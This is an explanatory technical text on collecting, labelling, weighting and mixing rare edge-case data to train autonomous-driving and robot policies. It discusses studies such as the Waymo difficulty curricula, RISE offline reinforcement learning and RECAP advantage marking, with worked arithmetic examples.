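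### Choosing recordings from a fleet

A fleet of cars records real dangers that no simulator designer thought of, but these dangers are rare among hours of ordinary driving. Developers can use automatic triggers to select which parts of the recordings to keep, though each trigger misses different kinds of danger.

| Trigger | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A safety driver takes over | Situations that a person judged dangerous | Dangers that the person did not notice |
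| Hard braking | Late reactions | Near misses in which nobody braked |
| The policy disagrees with the human driver | States where the policy would have acted differently | Mistakes that both would make |
| A model predicts high difficulty | Scenes that resemble earlier simulated failures | Kinds of failure that the simulations lacked |

Takeovers come with a recorded human response, but they are scarce. Feng and colleagues cite a California report for 2021 that implies about one takeover per 50,000 miles for leading driverless cars. At that rate, 100 cars each driving 100 miles a day would record one every five days. The rate also depends on how cautious the safety drivers are, and critics consider it a biased measure of safety.

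A developer can detect disagreements between a policy and a human driver by running the policy in the background while the person drives. The policy's commands do not reach the car, and the computer saves the recording when they differ enough from the driver's. Liu and Feng attribute this idea, known as shadow mode, to Tesla, but note that the literature gives no details. Many disagreements are harmless, for example when either of two lanes would do. Because the policy never acts, shadow mode does not show where the policy's errors would have taken the car.

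Even a good trigger selects mostly false alarms if the event is rare enough. Suppose one stretch of driving in 100,000 contains a near miss, and a hard-braking trigger catches 90% of these but also fires on one ordinary stretch in 1,000. Out of ten million stretches, it selects 90 near misses and about 10,000 others. Near misses make up less than 1% of the selection, although that is almost 900 times their share of the original data. The developer still needs a person or a second program to separate them from the false alarms.

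### Training on the hardest recordings

Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues at Waymo tested whether selecting recordings by predicted difficulty improves a driving policy (*Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, 2022). They started with more than 14,000 hours of driving, split into over five million ten-second segments. In a sample they inspected, the recording car was the only moving road user in about half the segments.

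The company already tested experimental planning programs by running them on recorded driving segments in simulation. Bronstein and colleagues used the results to train a difficulty model on 5,600 segments in which a program had caused a collision or near miss and 80,000 in which it had not. The model then scored new segments without simulating them. The training data included results from several planning programs so that the scores would reflect the difficulty of the scene rather than the quirks of one program.

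They divided the segments into ten equal groups by score and trained the same kind of policy on different selections. Each policy used a tenth of the available data, except for one trained on all of it. One selection used fixed shares, with about 57% of the examples coming from the hardest group. Another began with equal shares and gradually raised the hardest group's share to about 36%. The table gives average results over ten training runs on 20,000 randomly chosen test segments. "Any failure" means a collision, leaving the road or leaving the route.

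| Training data | Collisions | Any failure | Progress along the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1.46% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| Random tenth | 1.50% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| Fixed emphasis on hard segments | 1.17% | 3.07% | 80.7% |
| Gradually increasing emphasis | 1.25% | 2.92% | 80.5% |

Training on a random tenth of the recordings worked as well as training on the full set, but training on the easiest tenth led to almost three times as many collisions. These results support the view that what the data contains matters more than how much of it there is.

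Emphasising hard segments has a smaller and less certain benefit. The main result is a 15% reduction in collisions with the gradual schedule compared with the full set. This difference is about twice its standard error, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. The abstract also reports 14% better adherence to the route, but that difference is only 1.3 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

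Training on only the hardest tenth gave low collision rates in hard test segments, but the policy left its route or the road more often in easy ones. The next section discusses this side effect. The method reduces storage and training time, but the fleet still had to record all the segments before the model could score them. It would reduce driving only if developers used the scores to send cars to difficult places.

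A difficult segment may not contain a near-failure state. The difficulty model predicts whether an experimental planning program would get into trouble, but the recording shows what the expert did, and the expert may have slowed down early and kept a wide margin. Such recordings teach the policy to avoid danger but not necessarily to recover from it.

### The responses a recording leaves out

A recorded near miss shows one response and its outcome. Suppose a driver at 30 metres per second notices a stalled car 50 metres ahead and swerves into the next lane. With a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the driver moves two metres sideways in one second while travelling 30 metres forward, so the swerve avoids a collision that braking would not. The recording does not show what the driver would have done with a lorry in the next lane, so a policy trained on it may learn to swerve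 whenever a stalled car appears.

With reinforcement learning in a simulator, a policy can start from the same recording and try several responses. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), also from Waymo, combined imitation with reinforcement learning on over 100,000 miles of urban driving, using a simple reward. The researchers grouped the test scenes by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in easy scenes that the recordings covered thoroughly, while the combination reduced failures in the hardest scenes by more than 38%. This gain came from changing the training method, not from collecting more edge data, which suggests that a policy cannot learn everything in hard recordings just by copying them.

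Both Waymo studies are from 2022, so their percentages may not hold for current driving policies, but the shortage they addressed remains. In July 2026, *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* still described real critical events as rare and expensive to collect. It proposes a risk field, a measure of danger that gives a learning program feedback throughout a run instead of only after a crash.

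Trying other responses in a simulator also requires a model of how other road users would have reacted. If the model is wrong about how a cyclist reacts to a swerving car, the simulator can reward a manoeuvre that would cause a crash on the road. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, point out that the data for such models often contains only typical behaviour. They used a theory of human decision-making with limited rationality to estimate how likely rarer behaviour is and to generate new traffic situations.

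## Labelling, weighting and mixing edge data with ordinary data

Recordings of near-failures often mix good actions with bad ones. A robot arm that rescues a tipping cup has usually knocked it first, and a driver who swerves around a stalled car may have looked up too late. Before training, the developer has to decide which of these actions the policy should copy and how much weight to give them relative to ordinary data.

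### Why a failed run cannot simply be cloned

Behaviour cloning treats every recorded action as correct. Suppose a plug is resting against the rim of its socket. In 20 recorded runs an operator pulled back and succeeded, and in 60 runs a half-trained policy kept pushing and failed. A network that models the distribution of recorded actions learns to push three times out of four. A network that minimises squared error learns their average, a half-strength push that appears in none of the runs.

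In *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Scalise and colleagues (2025) tested a physical robot that had to attach a leg in a furniture assembly task. A policy cloned from expert runs succeeded 25% of the time. When they added a larger set of failed and clumsy runs and cloned all the runs, the success rate fell to zero.

Cloning everything can sometimes help. In the simulated peg task, adding the poor runs raised success from 8% to 34%, presumably because those runs contained many good actions before they went wrong. But a developer cannot easily tell in advance whether cloning everything will help or hurt with a given dataset.

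In *RePO-VLA*, Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out a similar problem with successful recoveries. The recording contains a mistake followed by its correction, so a policy that copies the whole run learns to make the mistake too, and may even learn to treat it as the normal step before the correction.

### Keeping the useful part of a run

One remedy is to cut out the bad actions. RaC drops the policy's own actions from every run in which a person stepped in. Liufu and colleagues cut the recording where the correction begins and store what follows as a new run that starts in the bad state.

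In a second stage of training they bring the mistakes back, but with a label between 0 and 1 on every frame. Successful runs and corrections get 1, and the stretch that led into the error gets 0. In a run that failed outright, the label at step t of T is

v = V · (1 − t/T)³

where V measures how closely the run resembles successful ones. If V is 0.8, the label is 0.58 a tenth of the way through and 0.1 at the halfway point. The policy receives the label as an extra input during training, and in use it always receives 1.

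The formula only roughly estimates where a run went wrong. A run that was flawless until its last second gets low labels for many good actions. Even so, average success after deliberately induced errors rose from 20% to 75%. The method also adds recovery recordings, so we can't tell how much of this gain came from the labels.

A simpler filter keeps every successful run and discards the rest. Researchers call this filtered behaviour cloning, and it tends to remove the edge data. If a robot makes equal numbers of attempts from the centre and the rim of a table, and succeeds in 90% of those from the centre and 10% of those from the rim, the filtered set contains nine central starts for every one at the rim. Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024), in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, observed this narrowing when a robot hung a roll of tape on a hook. Its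 successful runs also followed straighter, more uniform paths than the human demonstrations.

### Learning the way back from mixed recordings

A failed run still records where its actions led. Offline reinforcement learning uses this information to train a policy from a fixed set of recordings with rewards attached, without new trials. RISE, a method from Huang, Scalise and colleagues, only needs a reward of 1 for every step in an expert's run and 0 for every step in any other run.

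From these, a network learns Q(s, a), the discounted reward that follows action a in state s:

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γV(s′)

Here r is the reward for the step, V(s′) is the value of the next state, and γ is the discount per step. If γ is 0.9 and the expert's runs never end, a state on the expert's path is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. A state from which recorded actions lead back to that path in three steps is worth 10 × 0.9³, or 7.3. If the way back takes ten steps, the value is 3.5, and if no recorded action leads back, it is zero. The policy therefore learns to take the quickest way back to states where it can copy the expert. That route can combine pieces of several failed runs.

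In use, a second network, trained on all the recorded runs, proposes several actions, and the robot carries out the one with the highest Q. This worked poorly at first because two runs almost never pass through exactly the same state. In each state, the network proposed only what one run had done there, so the robot could not switch to a better run nearby. RISE widens the range of proposed actions by penalising the network for responding very differently to similar states and by copying actions between states whose camera images look alike.

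The table gives success rates in per cent. In "play" data, a person moves objects around without completing the task. ILID, an earlier method, clones only the parts of non-expert runs that lead to the expert's states.

| Task | Extra data | Clone expert runs | Clone everything | ILID | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lampshade (physical) | Play | 17.5 | 45.0 | 57.5 | 82.5 |
| Cloth folding (physical) | Play | 0 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
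| Furniture leg (physical) | Failed or poor runs | 25 | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Peg (simulated) | Play | 18.7 | 0 | 35.3 | 50.7 |
| Threading (simulated) | Play | 17.3 | 0 | 20.3 | 22.7 |
| Peg (simulated) | Failed or poor runs | 8.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 | 56.0 |
| Mug clean-up (simulated) | Failed or poor runs | 31.3 | 32.7 | 24.7 | 40.7 |

RISE also learned from its own attempts. After two rounds of adding its successful runs to the expert set and its failed runs to the other set, its success rate on the lampshade task rose from 20% to 60% without further demonstrations.

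The results are good evidence that the training method determines whether poor data helps or harms. They are weaker evidence that poor data is worth collecting in place of more expert data, because the objects in the play-data tests started in a wider region than the expert had covered, and none of the competing policies had expert demonstrations from that wider region. The smoothing also blurs actions that need to be precise, and Huang, Scalise and colleagues acknowledge that the developer has to know where precision matters. Threading, a high-precision task, had the smallest gain in the table.

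Mirchandani and colleagues had less success with IDQL, the algorithm that RISE builds on. They trained it on a policy's own successes and failures in three simulated tasks, and it did no better than cloning the successes alone. They suspected that the dataset was too small to estimate Q from images. Another possible cause is IDQL's narrow choice of actions, which RISE corrects, since plain IDQL also scored zero on the furniture leg.

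### Telling the policy which actions were good

Instead of discarding bad actions, a developer can mark them and let the policy learn the difference. The robotics company Physical Intelligence used this approach at a large scale in November 2025. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, call their method RECAP. One round has five steps:

1. Run the policy on the task and note whether each run succeeds. In some runs, a person takes over to correct mistakes.
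2. Train a value network on all the runs to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.
3. Use this network to calculate the advantage of each action, which measures how much it helped.
4. Mark the action as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and as negative otherwise. Train the policy on all the actions, with the mark as an extra input.
5. In use, always give the policy the positive mark.

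The advantage compares the network's prediction before an action with its prediction 50 steps, or one second, later. If the robot was 400 steps from success and is now 300 steps away, it has made 100 steps of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is +50. If it has instead dropped the coffee cup and now needs 500 steps, the advantage is −150.

Amin and colleagues generally set the threshold so that about 40% of the new data for a task counts as positive, rather than setting it at the average. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, only 10% counted as positive. They always mark human corrections as positive, which assumes that the person's response was good.

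In the plug example, the policy cloned from all the runs pulls back 25% of the time. Suppose 80% of the recorded pulls and 10% of the pushes earn a positive mark. Among positive actions, the share of pulls is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.075), or 73%, and this is how often the policy pulls back when it receives the positive mark. The developer can strengthen the preference further with the formula

π(a) ∝ π_all(a) · (π_pos(a) / π_all(a))^β

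where π_all is the policy without a mark and π_pos is the policy with a positive one. Setting β to 1 gives 73% again, and setting it to 2 gives 96%. Amin and colleagues warn that high values can produce overly aggressive motions.

No value of β helps if none of the recorded runs includes a recovery. *Learning to Fold* (2026), an account of a prizewinning entry in a clothes-folding contest, describes this limit. The entrant's first demonstrations contained no failures or recoveries, so they were a good base for refining the policy but a poor source of recovery behaviour. Marking actions, or training more often on those with a high advantage, only shifts the policy towards good actions it already produces.

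### What happened in the coffee bar and on the chessboard

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on three physical tasks. The robot had 200 seconds to make a double espresso, 600 seconds to assemble, label and stack a cardboard box, and 200 or 500 seconds to fold laundry, depending on the garment. They collected 414 autonomous runs and 429 runs with human corrections for the espresso task. They collected 450 autonomous runs and 287 with corrections for the hardest laundry task, which covered 11 kinds of garment.

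On these two tasks, successes per hour more than doubled and the failure rate roughly halved compared with a policy fine-tuned on demonstrations. The success rate reached at least 90% on every task except the hardest laundry task. The gains include the effect of having more data of every kind, because no competing policy was trained on the same number of operator hours of ordinary demonstrations.

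Amin and colleagues laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the earlier policy to fold it incorrectly, and collected two rounds of 600 runs from that position. Success rose to 97%. According to the main text, the policy learned this without human corrections, but the appendix lists 658 runs with corrections for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much the corrections contributed.

Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, found no such benefit. Their robot arm had to move a chess king between two named squares. In simulation, they trained one policy on 1,000 demonstrations and another on 10,000, then added to each training set an equal number of that policy's own runs. None of filtered cloning, RECAP-style marks or simple success-or-failure marks beat plain cloning by more than the noise in 1,000 test trials. The failed runs, which only the policies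 with marks could use, brought no measurable benefit.

The marks had some effect. One policy succeeded in 30% of trials with the positive mark, 26% with no mark and 24% with the negative mark. Kripner and Straka also built an automatic coach that took over when failure was imminent, but about 1,000 coached runs gave no consistent gain.

The result suggests that RECAP's success depends on more than collecting failures and labelling them. It does not directly refute RECAP, because Kripner and Straka left out the original's human corrections and its pretraining with marks, which drew on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. They also studied only one task, with one training run per setting.

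### When half the training data is dangerous

Even with good labels, a developer must decide how often edge cases should appear in training. Suppose a hazard, such as ice on a bend, occurs in one case out of 1,000 but makes up half of the training set because the developer has collected so many examples of it. The policy cannot observe the ice directly, only a cue, perhaps a dark sheen on the road, which is 20 times as likely with ice as without it.

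On real roads, the odds of ice are 1 to 999 before a dark sheen appears. The sheen multiplies them by 20, which gives 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%. In the training set, the odds start at 1 to 1 and become 20 to 1, so the policy learns a probability of 95%. It brakes at every dark sheen, and on real roads about 50 of every 51 stops are needless.

The importance weights p/q from the previous section correct this, with p as the real frequency and q as the frequency in the training set:

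- For hazards, 0.001/0.5 = 0.002.
- For ordinary cases, 0.999/0.5 = 1.998.

With these weights, the training odds after the cue return to 20 × 0.002/1.998, or about 2%.

An accurate probability does not mean that the car should ignore the ice, however. Assume that braking always prevents a crash and that failing to brake on ice always causes one. If p is the probability of ice, braking is worthwhile when

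p × (cost of a crash) > (1 − p) × (cost of a needless stop)

After the cue, this holds whenever a crash is more than 999/20, or about 50, times as bad as a needless stop. Most crashes are far worse than that, so in this example the policy with the distorted probability takes the right action.

It does so by luck. A policy that brakes whenever its learned probability exceeds 50% acts as if a crash were 999 times as bad as a stop, because hazards fill half of the training set. It would brake even on a cue that was only twice as likely on ice, when the real probability would be 0.2%. If the developer judges a crash to be 200 times as bad as a stop, hazards should make up about 17% of the training set, which gives starting odds of 200 to 999. The developer should base this share on how bad each error is, not on how many icy recordings they happened to collect.

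If the system estimates the probability explicitly, the developer should preferably keep that estimate accurate and apply the penalties for errors afterwards, so that they can be changed without retraining. A cloned policy, however, usually outputs only an action. If it minimises squared error and the expert brakes fully on ice and not at all otherwise, the corrected weights teach it to apply 2% of full braking after the cue, which is too little to help on ice and unwanted elsewhere.

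### When the mixture matters

The braking problem arises because the camera cannot detect the ice, so the same observation calls for different actions. If the ice were visible, a sufficiently flexible network could learn to brake on ice and drive normally elsewhere, whatever the mixture. Mirchandani and colleagues varied the share of human data in training between 25% and 75%, with the rest coming from the policy's own successes, and found almost no effect. This may be because both sources showed good ways to do the same task.

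Mixing edge data with ordinary data matters more when a policy has little capacity. The linear learner trained only on edge data handled small offsets badly, and a small model trained on disturbed demonstrations moved its gripper back and forth instead of grasping a cup. Larger networks can also lose ordinary skill if later training includes too little ordinary data. This may be why the Waymo policy trained on only the hardest tenth of recordings did worse in easy scenes. It also made less progress along its route, which is consistent with overcautious driving.

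In *It's Not Just More Demos*, D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026) observed the same trade-off when they repaired simulated robot policies that failed under changed lighting, backgrounds or surfaces. They fine-tuned each policy on its original demonstrations plus a small repair set. Giving the repair examples 50% to 75% of the weight of the original ones worked well in early trials, while larger weights tended to worsen performance in ordinary conditions.

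The choice of repair examples also mattered. On a task in which one arm hands a cube to another, 20 randomly chosen examples lowered success in ordinary conditions from 96% to 80%, while success was 97% with 20 examples chosen for their variety. Each method had only three training runs, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

### More corners than anyone can visit

Better labels and weights cannot make up for situations missing from the data. The number of corners doubles with each added condition, from 1,024 with ten conditions to about 1.07 billion with thirty. At one minute per run, visiting every corner once would take about 17 hours with ten conditions and about 2,000 years with thirty.

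Developers do not need every corner if only a few conditions interact. Eight well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair of limits among thirty conditions. But a failure that needs three or more extremes at once may not appear in any of the eight. Repairing one condition at a time is also unreliable. When D'urso and colleagues fine-tuned a policy on a single kind of visual change, it still failed every trial in at least one of their 22 test conditions.

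Known failures are also a poor guide to failures that nobody has anticipated. D'urso and colleagues tested their repaired policies with new colours, shadow angles and distracting objects. In a cube-stacking task, carefully chosen repair sets had little advantage over random ones of the same size, and very large random sets did best. Broad data sometimes happens to cover weaknesses that the developer did not look for when building a targeted set.

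Repeated runs also wear equipment. Mirchandani and colleagues had a robot hang an oven mitt on a hook. About once in 100 runs the mitt fell out of reach or got stuck, so they tied a string to it. Over several hundred runs in a day, the success rate of an unchanged policy fell substantially, then returned to normal after the mitt had rested for a few hours. They suspect that handling gradually deformed the cloth. A developer who tested ordinary data in the morning and edge data in the afternoon could mistake this decline for an effect of the data.

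Judging the outcomes was also difficult. On a sock-folding task, a classifier trained on about 900 labelled runs was still wrong about 15% of the time. Such errors put failures among the runs the policy is supposed to copy.

### What the same effort could buy

The money for edge data could instead pay for more ordinary demonstrations. Mirchandani and colleagues studied a related choice on seven simulated and physical tasks, with more than 10,000 physical test runs and over 100 hours of autonomous data collection. Training a policy on its own successful runs typically improved it by around 10%. A modest number of extra human demonstrations often helped more, even when there were ten times as many autonomous runs.

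This is an argument against autonomous data rather than against edge data, because successful autonomous runs come mostly from states that the policy already handles. In another part of the study, people gave full demonstrations from starting positions near those where the policy had failed. These improved the policy more than an equal number of human demonstrations from random positions, although in one of the two tasks the advantage shrank as the number grew. Autonomous runs from the same difficult positions were no better than those from random positions. The comparison was by number of demonstrations, so it leaves out the time spent finding the failures.

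Simulated demonstrations are another alternative. Kripner and Straka fine-tuned their chess policy on 128 demonstrations from the physical arm. The policy succeeded in 2 of 25 trials when they started from a general-purpose model, and in 18 of 25 when they first trained that model on 10,000 simulated demonstrations. The program that generated the simulated demonstrations imitated human imprecision and retried after missed grasps, so the data was varied and included some recoveries.

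In July 2026, D'urso and colleagues proposed selecting data by where a policy's responses are fragile. Their program changes the appearance of a recorded scene, such as its lighting, without changing the task, and measures how much the policy's action changes. Since the correct action is the same in both versions, a large change indicates a weakness. Across their test conditions, the rank correlation between this measure and the failure rate was 0.88 on one task and 0.95 on the other.

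The program groups examples by how the action changed and chooses a set that covers as many different responses as possible, with extra weight for large ones. Picking the examples with the largest movements would often select many examples of the same weakness. The table compares selection methods with the same number of repair examples.

| Task and number of examples | No repair | Random | Largest movement | Varied responses |
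|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over a cube, 20 | 30% | 56% | 74% | 96% |
| Stacking cubes, 30 | 32% | 60% | 63% | 76% |

Random selection needed roughly 100 to 500 examples to match the varied set on the first task. The most extreme examples were not the most useful, so looking for the worst cases may not be the best way to collect edge data. The study covers only changes in appearance, where the old action remains correct. It does not test recovery from a slip or collision, and the researchers have not tried the method on a physical robot.

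### What a fair comparison needs

None of these studies directly tests whether an hour spent collecting edge data is more useful than an hour spent collecting ordinary data. A fair test would give each method the same number of operator hours, including time spent waiting for failures, resetting the scene and supervising runs that needed no help. It would also vary the objects, positions and lighting as much in the ordinary data as in the edge data. Otherwise the edge data may produce better results only because it is more varied, as may have happened when an adversarial operator moved fruit around a table.

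Comparisons between datasets also require equal training. In one of Kripner and Straka's experiments, a final stretch of training in which the updates gradually shrank to zero raised a policy's success rate from 29% to 60% without any new data. A difference that large could easily hide the effect of a better dataset or be mistaken for one. Small tests are another source of error. A researcher needs about 350 trials with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70%.

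Evaluations should report results for ordinary and edge cases separately. Liufu and colleagues' benchmark first scores the undisturbed task. It then creates a standardized error, confirms that the robot is in a bad state, and scores the recovery from there. A policy therefore cannot earn a better recovery score just by grasping more accurately at the start. Gao and colleagues recommend also reporting how often people had to intervene, how many physical interactions the robot needed and how many safety incidents occurred.

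Separate scores for edge and ordinary cases let a developer work out whether edge data is worth adding. Suppose it raises success in edge cases from 40% to 80% but lowers it in ordinary cases from 98% to 95%. If edge cases make up 1% of real runs, overall success falls from 97.4% to 94.9%, and the edge data is worth adding only if an edge failure is at least 7.4 times as bad as an ordinary one. If they make up 10%, overall success rises from 92.2% to 93.5%, and the edge data is worth adding even if all failures are equally bad.
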